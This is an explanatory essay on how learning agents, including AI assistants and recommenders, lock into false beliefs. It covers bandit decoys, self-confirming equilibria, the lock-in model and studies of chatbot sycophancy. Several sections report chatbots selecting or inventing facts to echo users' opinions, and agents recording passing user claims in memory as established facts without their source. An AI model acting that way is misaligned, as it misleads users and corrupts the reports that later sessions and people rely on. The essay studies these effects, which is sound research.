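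In the travel example, suppose the assistant knows that the principal approves 60% of cheap trips, and the principal has refused the only fast trip it has offered. The assistant estimates a one in three chance that the principal will approve a second fast trip, so offering one instead of a cheap trip loses 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 approvals on average. In return, the assistant might discover that fast trips are better, which it considers 16% likely. The expected improvement, counting zero if fast trips are no better, is 0.021 approvals per trip.

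If the assistant values each trip 10% less than the one before, all later trips together count as much as nine present ones. Even if one more offer revealed the approval rate exactly, it would be worth at most 9 × 0.021 = 0.19 approvals. This is less than the assistant expects to lose by making the offer, so it is right to give up, given what it believes. If it discounts each trip by only 1%, then by the same calculation it gives up after at most three refusals. A principal who approves 80% of fast trips has a 0.8% chance of refusing the first three, so a more patient assistant is less likely to make this permanent mistake but can still make it.

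An agent can also stop learning while it is still unsure. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the chance of selling to a customer at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Suppose the seller thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being right. The weighted average of the two formulas is then 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximizes expected revenue is 1. But at that price, both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale. Each sale or refusal therefore has a Bayes factor of 1, so the seller's beliefs never change and it charges the same price forever. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 8% of the possible revenue if the first is right and 6% if the second is.

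Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts at a different price can still converge to this uninformative one if they maximize revenue from the next customer only. The economist Andrew McLennan had shown in 1984 that the same can happen to a seller who plans ahead optimally but discounts the future, even with a continuous range of prices to choose from.

### Self-confirming beliefs and decoys

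The travel assistant has reached what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this as a state in which each player responds optimally to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play but can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. The assistant correctly predicts how the principal, who is the other player here, responds to cheap trips. But it never offers fast ones, so it keeps its mistaken belief about how the principal would respond to them.

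Whether an agent can get stuck like this depends on what its experience with one option reveals about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for agents that always take the option that looks best. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if it meets two conditions:

1. The option that is best under the false hypothesis is in fact not the best.
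2. The false hypothesis is correct about how good that option is.

The hypothesis that the principal approves 60% of cheap trips and 33% of fast ones is a decoy for the travel assistant. Slivkins and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of options and hypotheses, an agent that has tried each option once can get stuck forever if a decoy exists, though the probability may be very small. Without a decoy, the agent's total loss grows only logarithmically with time, so its average loss per decision shrinks toward zero.

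Suppose, for example, that the assistant knew the two approval rates add up to 140%. If it learned that the principal approves 60% of cheap trips, it could infer that they approve 80% of fast ones without offering any. Few assistants have such information. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind can fail in most standard bandit problems.

Changing circumstances can give the agent evidence it has stopped seeking. On some days a fast trip may cost hardly more than a cheap one, and an assistant that has learned how price affects approval would then offer the fast trip. Slivkins and colleagues find that agents that always choose the best-looking option succeed if the situations they face are diverse enough and an option's value depends linearly on its features. In large experiments they cite, agents needed deliberate exploration in some settings and did well without it in others.

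### When the agent's model is also wrong

More experiments would cure the travel assistant, because its hypothesis space includes the truth. A misspecified agent can hold a self-confirming belief even if it keeps trying every option. To describe such cases, Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, replace the requirement that beliefs be correct about what happens with the requirement that they fit it as well as any hypothesis the agent considers. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise an agent incurs by using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

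1. Its actions are optimal given its beliefs.
2. It believes only hypotheses that minimize this divergence for the data that those actions produce.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learning agent's behavior settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. When the agent's hypothesis space contains the truth, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent random draws, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't know that an unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one, and assumes that any change is due to the feedback. The instructor also dislikes lying, and so dislikes praising a below-average performance or criticizing an above-average one, more strongly the further the performance is from the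 average.

At first the instructor criticizes only below-average performances. Students then improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticize performances that are slightly above average. If the penalty for lying is two units per standard deviation, the instructor criticizes about 81% of performances in equilibrium. Criticism then appears to improve performance by 0.33 standard deviations, and praise appears to worsen it by 1.43. The instructor sees plenty of results from both but never learns that neither affects performance, because none of the hypotheses the instructor considers allows for that.

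A mistake about one thing can also distort what an agent learns about another. In Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, a manager overrates their own ability and never questions it. The manager uses Bayes' rule to learn how able a teammate is, and decides how much work to delegate. A simple version of the model is:

output = manager's ability + teammate's ability − k × mismatch

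The mismatch is the distance between the amount of work delegated and the ideal amount, which is scaled to equal the teammate's ability. Suppose both true abilities are 0, the manager believes their own is 1, and k is 0.5. At first the manager delegates the right amount and expects an output of 1, but the average output is 0. The manager infers that the teammate is worse than expected and delegates less, which lowers output and makes the teammate look even worse. The process ends when the manager rates the teammate at −2. The manager then expects an output of 1 − 2 = −1, which matches the team's actual average because the mismatch of 2 reduces output by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

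| Manager's view of own ability | Cost of a mismatch (k) | Final view of the teammate if delegation stays at 0 | Final view if the manager adjusts delegation | Output lost by adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 1 | 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 |
| Too low by 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Too low by 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The overconfident manager would have done better by never acting on what they learned. The damage is also greatest when delegating the right amount matters most, because a more harmful mismatch produces worse results for the manager to explain. An underconfident manager is pleasantly surprised and delegates too much, but the resulting losses then move their view of the teammate back toward the truth. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the loss from underconfidence can't exceed the size of the original mistake, while the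 loss from overconfidence can be many times larger.

They also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, beliefs are certain to converge to this kind of steady state, where the agent predicts average output correctly. The remaining errors look like ordinary noise, so a statistical test won't reveal the problem. If output depends only on the team's total ability, the mistake about ability does no harm, because an error about the teammate cancels it exactly.

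Experiments with people support parts of this theory. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made those beliefs less accurate. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) gave people incorrectly marked tests and tracked what they concluded about the marker's accuracy. The researchers found no effect in underconfident participants.

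### Why a correct model may not be enough

The overconfident manager has a fixed false belief, and the travel assistant can offer only two kinds of trip. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (December 2026), Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto proved that an agent with neither limitation still generally doesn't learn the truth.

The agent chooses an action x, which can be any number in a range, and observes an outcome y:

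y = α + βx + noise

This is the standard linear regression model. In their advertising example, x is the size of a campaign, y is sales, α is what the firm would sell without the campaign, and β is the return on it. The firm knows the formula is right and the noise follows a bell curve. It starts with a bell-curve prior that rules out no values of α and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A campaign of size x costs x² ÷ 2, so the most profitable size is β. To maximize its expected profit in each period, the firm sets x equal to its current estimate of β.

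Suppose α and β are both 10. The firm can then be wrong about both in ways that cancel out:

| Estimated return | Estimated sales without a campaign | Campaign size | Average sales, expected and actual | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 10 (correct) | 10 | 110 | 60 |
| 8 | 26 | 8 | 90 | 58 |
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 47.5 |
| 12 | −14 | 12 | 130 | 58 |

Each of these beliefs is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A firm that holds the belief in the second row runs a campaign of size 8, expects sales of 90 and gets 90. It could discover its mistake by running a campaign of a different size. At size 10, for example, it would expect sales of 106 and get 110.

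The firm in the model does vary its campaigns, because random noise in sales keeps changing its estimates and the campaign size follows them. One might expect this variation to reveal the truth eventually. Whether it does depends on the precision of the estimated return, which is one divided by the variance of the firm's belief about β. If D is the gap between the new campaign and the average size of past ones, and n is the number of past campaigns (with the prior counted as some number of extra ones), then:

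new precision = old precision + [n ÷ (n + 1)] × D²

A campaign of average size adds no precision to the agent's estimate. Kaji and colleagues show that the agent learns the truth only if precision grows without limit, so the squared gaps between each campaign's size and the average must add up to infinity.

They don't, because small gaps lead to smaller ones. When a campaign is close to the average size, its result carries little information about β, so the estimate moves only a little. The next campaign then moves only a little too. Once the firm has a lot of data, the relationship is approximately:

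new gap = (1 + response × noise ÷ precision) × old gap

The response, which is 1 in this example, is how much the action changes when the estimated return rises by one unit. The noise is as often positive as negative, so the multiplier in brackets averages 1, but repeated multiplication still tends to shrink the gap. If the multiplier were 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, multiplying once by each would leave 75% of the gap, and multiplying ten times by each would leave less than 6%. This effect weakens as precision grows, and most of the difficulty of the proof is in showing that precision still stops growing at a finite value.

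The theorem applies to any rule for choosing actions that meets two conditions when the agent is nearly certain:

1. **Smoothness:** a small change in beliefs causes a small change in the action, with no sudden jumps.
2. **Transversality:** the action responds to changes in the estimated return that the current action can't test.

The second condition needs some explanation. Let a and b be the agent's estimates of α and β, and let h(a, b) be the action it would take if it were certain of them. If b rises by a small amount and a falls by x times that amount, the predicted outcome at x stays the same, so data collected at x can't distinguish the new belief from the old. Transversality requires the action to change anyway:

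∂h/∂b ≠ h × ∂h/∂a

The advertising firm sets h = b. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 0, so the condition holds.

Wherever both conditions hold, the agent has zero probability of learning the truth. For almost every such pair of α and β, its estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. An agent that understands its own rule could work this out before it starts. Kaji and colleagues also prove that an agent that starts out sure enough of a belief close to a wrong equilibrium will very probably stay near that equilibrium.

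The theorem doesn't determine how large the error will be. In the table, a firm that is wrong about the return by 2 loses only 2 out of 60 in profit, and one that is wrong by 5 loses 12.5. Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers who shared a prior centered on the true values and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods, 56% underestimated the return on advertising and overestimated their sales without it, and 44% made the opposite mistake.

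### Which rules escape

A firm that sets its spending by a rule of thumb, such as a base budget plus a multiple of the estimated return, fails to learn, just as the profit-maximizing firm does. A firm that always spends up to a fixed cap also fails to learn, because its spending never varies.

An agent that aims at a fixed outcome can learn the truth. Suppose it wants y to equal a target and always picks the x it predicts will achieve this. If its beliefs change but the predicted outcome at x doesn't, it has no reason to change x, so transversality fails. The multiplier that shrank the gaps in the advertising example disappears. In a case Kaji and colleagues work out, the agent keeps making small adjustments toward the target, which shrink so slowly that the sum of their squares is infinite. If its prior is concentrated near the truth, it learns the truth with probability close to one.

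Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* that varying its actions on purpose to gain information isn't enough for an agent to escape false beliefs if it discounts the future at all. As the agent becomes surer of its beliefs, the value of another experiment falls until it no longer justifies the variation that learning requires. For almost all values of α and β in their three examples (advertising, pricing and controlling inflation), no strategy with a positive chance of learning the truth is optimal. Only an infinitely patient agent can act optimally and still have a chance of learning the truth. This extends Rothschild's result to agents that can adjust their actions by any amount.

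### What has to hold for an assistant

An assistant that adjusts the level of detail in its replies has a similar problem. It might overestimate how satisfied the principal would be with a bare answer and underestimate how much each extra paragraph helps. It will then write short replies and get exactly the ratings it expects. The theorem applies only under several conditions.

For an assistant to get stuck this way, ratings of its own replies must be its only evidence. Kaji and colleagues point out that their conclusion could change if the agent had outside data or if someone else required it to experiment. For an assistant, outside data would include a principal's unprompted request for more detail, or records from other users with similar tastes. The assistant could also ask the principal what they prefer. What the principal says is less useful if it repeats what the assistant told them,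 which is a separate problem.

The assistant stops learning only if the level of detail depends closely on its beliefs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If this randomness kept varying the level of detail by a steady amount, the squared gaps would add up to infinity and the assistant would learn. Randomness that changed only the wording would not help it learn. Different tasks may also call for different levels of detail, which would provide variation as the days when fast trips are cheap do.

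The theorem assumes that the principal's preference stays fixed and that ratings change linearly with the level of detail. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If the preference changes, the assistant should never become as certain as the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens. The theorem also doesn't cover an assistant that picks from a short list instead of a continuous range. The outcome for that assistant depends on whether its hypothesis space contains a decoy.

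These conditions make it hard to predict from theory alone how often assistants get stuck. They do suggest looking for assistants that have come to act the same way toward a person every time and get feedback only from that behavior.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, have long learned from people's responses to those choices. A system that underrates a person's interest in a category will seldom show items from it, so the person has few chances to reveal the interest. Researchers have studied these feedback loops in simulations and on real platforms.

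In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) separate two effects that people often confuse. They define a filter bubble as the narrow selection a system shows, and an echo chamber as a change in the person's interests caused by repeated exposure. They simulated a user who sees five items at a time. The user's interest in each item rises after a click and falls without one, and never returns to a fixed underlying taste. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. All except the one that chose at random soon narrowed both the selection and the user's strongest interests to the same five items.

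The recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them fastest. Two that had to learn the interests, and tried uncertain items along the way, narrowed them more slowly. Random exploration doesn't always protect against narrowing, though, because it can help a system find the items whose appeal grows most with exposure. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items could prevent the narrowing if the system limits how often it shows each item.

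Their simulations assume that exposure shapes interests in this way and show what follows if it does. The evidence they cite from real platforms is mixed. A 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens found that both the range of films the system recommended and the range users engaged with narrowed over time. A 2015 study of political content on Facebook found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

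Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a large randomized experiment on a short-video platform that wanted people to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. Among treated users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

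Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and showed them so little of it that their ordinary behavior never gave the system enough evidence to change its recommendations. They call this condition an inaction zone. The campaign forced the system to show such videos, users responded, and the system kept recommending related content afterwards. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase. The explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in the platform's logs, though these include the later shift toward related content. The system was also learning what kept people watching, and late at night that may be a poor guide to what they want.

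If recommenders miss interests because they never test them, showing people some less certain choices should help. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes live experiments on another large short-video platform. The experiments split both users and videos between groups, so that videos discovered through exploration in one group didn't benefit the other. Exploration enlarged the pool of videos the system could usefully recommend, and the researchers linked this to a better long-term experience for users.

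*PIE* (2023) separated the benefit of seeing unfamiliar content from the benefit of the data it produces. Some users saw exploratory videos while the recommender learned nothing from their responses. Their strong connections with creators, a measure of lasting interest, rose by 0.55%. Other users saw no exploratory videos, but their recommender learned from the responses of people who did. This had a neutral effect on three of the four reported measures and raised the fourth by 0.28%. The extra data alone made little difference in that test, so the size of the self-reinforcing loop probably varies a good deal between systems.

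## Counting the agent's own guess as independent evidence

An assistant can mislead itself through what it says as well as through what it offers. Suppose the travel assistant guesses that its principal prefers cheap trips and writes, "You'll probably want the cheap one." The principal, who is busy, agrees. The assistant then treats the booking as evidence for its guess, although the guess helped produce the booking. This is double counting, which means treating evidence that derives from one's own earlier belief as independent support for that belief.

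The principal's agreement is still some evidence of what they prefer, because they could have refused. Its strength depends on how often they just go along with the agent. Suppose the principal follows the suggestion without thinking on a share d of trips. On the other trips, they choose for themselves and pick the kind they prefer 80% of the time. A principal who prefers cheap trips then accepts a suggested cheap trip with probability d + 0.8(1 − d), and one who prefers fast trips accepts it with probability d + 0.2(1 − d). Each time the principal accepts a cheap trip, the agent should multiply its odds that they prefer cheap trips by the first probability divided by the second.

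| How often the principal just goes along | What one acceptance should do to the odds | Belief in "cheap" after five acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Multiply by 4 | 99.9% |
| 50% of trips | Multiply by 1.5 | 88% |
| 80% of trips | Multiply by 1.14 | 66% |
| Always | Nothing | 50% |

A refusal keeps its full value as evidence because the principal refuses only when they choose for themselves. It should divide the odds by four, no matter how often they go along on other trips.

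Now suppose the principal prefers fast trips but goes along 80% of the time, and so accepts 84% of cheap suggestions. An assistant that ignores deference multiplies its odds on "cheap" by four after each acceptance. If its first guess is "cheap", it has at least a 68% chance of settling on that belief and never returning to even odds. The acceptance rate doesn't alert it to the error, because it expects someone who prefers cheap trips to accept about 80% of cheap suggestions. An assistant that allowed for the deference would recover, because it would give one refusal more weight than ten acceptances, and this principal refuses about one suggestion in six.

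### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled double counting between an AI system and the people who use it. In their model, N agents, some human and some artificial, estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every agent measures μ with some random error and hears the current estimates of the agents it trusts. It keeps two estimates of its own:

- **The private estimate, μ̂,** is the average of the agent's own measurements. Its precision p, again one divided by its variance, grows by the same amount each round.
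- **The aggregate estimate, ν̂,** combines the private estimate with what the agent has heard. Its precision is q. Other agents see only this estimate.

Let wᵢⱼ be the trust that agent i places in agent j. At 0, agent i ignores j. At 1, it takes j's stated precision at face value, and at 0.5 it counts only half of it. A value above 1 means that agent i gives j more weight than its own evidence of the same precision. The update equations are:

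qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + [the sum of wᵢⱼ × qⱼ(t) over every agent j]

ν̂ᵢ(t+1) = [pᵢ(t+1) × μ̂ᵢ(t+1) + the sum of wᵢⱼ × qⱼ(t) × ν̂ⱼ(t) over every agent j] ÷ qᵢ(t+1)

With full trust, these equations would follow from Bayes' rule if each agent's report were independent of the listener's evidence. But agent j's estimate may already include what agent i told it earlier, in which case i counts its own measurements again.

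The trust values form a matrix. With one AI and two people who don't talk to each other, it looks like this:

| | Trust in the AI | Trust in person A | Trust in person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from each person, and λ₂ is how strongly each person believes the AI. Suppose the AI reports an estimate with one unit of precision. Each of the N − 1 people counts λ₂ of it and passes it on, and the AI counts λ₁ of what each of them returns. After one round trip, the one unit becomes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If that product is above 1, this recycled precision grows exponentially, while the precision from new measurements grows only linearly with time. The recycled precision eventually outweighs the measurements, and the group keeps growing more confident in an estimate that has stopped improving. This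 is called lock-in, where a mistaken belief persists however long the interaction continues.

For general trust matrices, the condition is that the spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix eventually scales a vector, and here it equals √[(N − 1)λ₁λ₂]. With one AI and 100 people, the group reaches the threshold when everyone discounts everyone else's stated precision by a factor of ten. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, so the threshold may be harder to exceed than it seems.

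### One person and one assistant

With a single person, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be above 1. If each party takes the other's stated precision exactly at face value, the pair is at that threshold. The results below come from working through the equations for such a pair, with each party taking one measurement per round. Errors are in units of the typical error of one measurement.

| Trust in each direction | λ₁λ₂ | Error they expect after 100 rounds | Typical actual error | In the long run |
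|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.075 | The error falls to zero |
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.081 | The error falls to zero |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.0008 | 0.15 | The error stays near 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | Practically zero | 0.43 | The error stays near 0.43 |

If the two had pooled their 200 measurements, the typical error would have been 0.071. With full mutual trust, their error is only slightly larger, but each is far too confident, as if they had taken 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 measurements rather than 200. With half trust, the discounting happens to offset the double counting almost exactly.

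Above the threshold, the earliest measurements dominate because they have gone around the loop most often. At a trust of 1.1, the pair ends up about as accurate as 42 measurements would have made it, however many more it takes. At a trust of 2, the equivalent is five or six measurements. Lock-in therefore requires at least one party to trust the other more than their own evidence of the same stated quality. For example, an assistant that discounts what the person tells it by a fifth (λ₁ = 0.8) gets locked in with a person who gives the assistant's word one and a half times the weight of their own (λ₂ = 1.5).

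The paper's main theorem appears to contain a misprint. It states that, above the threshold, the private estimate μ̂ has zero probability of converging to the truth. But μ̂ is an average of the agent's own independent measurements, so it converges to the truth whatever the agents believe about each other. The proof in the appendix defines the error as ν̂ − μ, the error of the aggregate estimate, and the theorem makes sense if it refers to ν̂ instead of μ̂. The result is also weaker than the phrase "false beliefs" may suggest, because a belief counts as false if it never becomes exactly right. The theorem doesn't specify how large the error will be, and the table shows that it can be modest.

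### Facts and a person's own values

The model suits questions such as whether a drug works, where μ is the same for everyone and both sides can investigate. It suits questions about a person's own preferences less well.

One difference is that the assistant can't taste the food or sit on the slow train, so everything it knows about this person's preference comes from the person. Setting the assistant's measurements to zero doesn't change the threshold. With full mutual trust, after 100 rounds the person would be as sure as if they had consulted their own feelings 2,550 times, because the assistant keeps repeating their earlier impressions back to them as if someone else had confirmed them.

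People also have good reason to keep λ₂ low on this subject. A vegetarian won't believe an assistant that tells them they love steak. People are likely to trust the assistant more on questions where they have no settled view, such as how cautiously to invest or how long a vacation should be.

A person can also go along with a suggestion without believing it. In the travel example, the principal never comes to think they prefer cheap trips, so only the assistant is wrong, and the principal can correct it by refusing more often. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, both sides become wrong together, so neither can correct the other. The person's preference could also move toward the guess, but the model doesn't cover this case because μ is fixed.

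An AI trained on everyone's approval can apply the formula for N people only to something they have in common, such as how long an answer should be. Qiu and colleagues note that developers mostly train language models on all users collectively. They argue that personalizing a model to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, because lock-in can occur with any number of agents.

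### A simulation and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to see whether something similar happens when beliefs are sentences. The simulated people started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether a declining population is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" and then restated their beliefs. The same model played the authority, and its only information was the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the range of opinions shrank and the group ended near one extreme. In a 200-round run on whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

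The instructions may explain part of this, because they described the authority as an expert and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages staying in the middle. No new evidence arrived during the runs, so the simulation shows opinions converging but does not test whether the group would have resisted evidence against its view, which is the harmful part of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues list this among the things to test next.

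They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the root and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if all concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

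If chatbots narrow people's ideas, this diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden topics.

If training on users' messages feeds the loop, the trend should also bend downward whenever a newly trained version replaces an old one. The researchers tested this with a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in a trend's slope at a known date. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three version changes. At the last one, though, only two of six measures bent significantly downward, and one bent weakly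 upward.

A further analysis compared each person's diversity before and after the updates among the most active 1% of users. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure wasn't (p = 0.07).

These results are weak evidence for lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of those differences could change what people type. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops occur. A narrower range of topics is also different from a false belief, and even less like an assistant's mistaken belief about one user.

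### When the chatbot agrees with the person

Other research looks at a single person who forms a view and hears it back from a chatbot. Language models often agree with whatever a user has said, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replies with a fact. Each fact points to the right answer 60% of the time, so each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. If twelve more replies support the wrong answer than the right one, the user becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer.

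In 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer. When the chatbot always chose or invented whatever best supported the user's latest opinion, half of them did. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Chatbots that made up facts at random misled users less often, so the harm came partly from echoing the user's opinion and not just from the falsehoods. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly.

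Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a person has seen one clue and picks a hypothesis with the probability that the clue gives it. A chatbot then produces further examples as though that hypothesis were true, and the person treats them as independent evidence. The average probability that people give each hypothesis doesn't change, but each person grows more certain. If the clue gave the truth a 30% chance, then after enough examples about 30% of people will be certain of the truth and 70% of something false.

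The same proof applies with the roles reversed. If a principal always behaves as the assistant's stated guess predicts, the assistant becomes certain without learning anything.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle, in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people start with a narrower rule, such as "increases by two", and a sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both.

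| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fit the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm, and neither difference between those two groups was statistically significant.

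The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. Sequences that fit the hypothesis led to fewer discoveries than sequences that broke it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The large gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is well supported, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Of the participants who saw random sequences, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to beliefs that people care about.

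### Telling an echo from a new report

An agent that knows which reports share an origin can correct for it. For reports with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ between them, a standard formula gives the number of independent reports that k of them are worth:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count as only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. At a correlation of 1, the reports are copies and count as one.

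In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models account for how closely reports are related when combining them as evidence. They gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and told them exactly how closely reports from the same source were related. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further instruction. Telling them to count each source only once made them less accurate, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent but more accurate when they were copies.

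This result is a reason not to give the travel assistant a simple rule, such as ignoring every suggestion the principal accepts. If the principal goes along half the time, each acceptance still carries some information, which the assistant would lose by ignoring it.

Smaller models do much worse with echoes. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two of them a single observation and then a chain of reports that relayed it, each quoting the model's own previous estimate. They told the models in the prompt that the reports added nothing new, but after eight relays the estimates had still moved by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to turn 50% into 73% or 27%. Both models had already been trained on the task with correct answers, yet in closely matched cases they barely distinguished a copy from a new observation. Extra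 training on where reports come from cut the drift by about 90%.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted false claims about invented people far more often when three outlets repeated them than when one did. A note explaining that the copies shared a source made no significant difference to these models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. Stronger models therefore seem able to discount repetition when told that the copies share a source. A real assistant often has no such note, and may have removed it itself.

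### Notes that a later session trusts

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an assistant's stored notes about a user contain a questionable claim. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never the right response to clutter and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant records in the user's profile that they prefer this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The assistant tells the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

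The note was partly right, since the user probably does prefer the method for their own home. But the assistant inferred that the method was good advice because the user believed in it, and the new session had no record of the conversation that would have shown the difference. Mao and colleagues call this persistent sycophancy.

Their benchmark has 1,600 tasks, which they ran with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task starts with five messages that contain the user's claim. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any notes the agent wrote, and ask three neutral questions in a new session. Another language model judges whether the answers rely on the claim. For 88% of the answers in a sample, its scores were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale.

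The answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Part of this gap could be because some claims are more tempting both to save and to believe. But comparing runs of the same task still leaves a gap of 28.4 percentage points. This comparison can't rule out that an agent more inclined to agree in a particular run might also have been more likely to save the claim.

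Agents often strengthened a claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, they recorded it as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure when the user had given it less authority. In 25%, they left out that it came from the user. OpenClaw, for instance, recorded one passing opinion as part of the user's background and philosophy. An agent that reads such a note in a later session can't discount it properly because the note doesn't show where the claim came from.

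Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a note to remember but only 23% of those presented as a passing opinion. Repeating a claim over several messages hardly changed how often agents saved it, but made later answers somewhat more likely to rely on the claim. Even when the follow-up questions came from a different domain, answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs with a saved note, compared with 17.8% of runs without one.

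Newer models fail less often. With Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the four model families with successive generations, a saved note raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8% for the newest models and from 47.3% to 75.9% for their predecessors. Mao and colleagues emphasize that the newer models' rate more than doubles, but the increase in percentage points is slightly smaller than for their predecessors, at 24 instead of 29.

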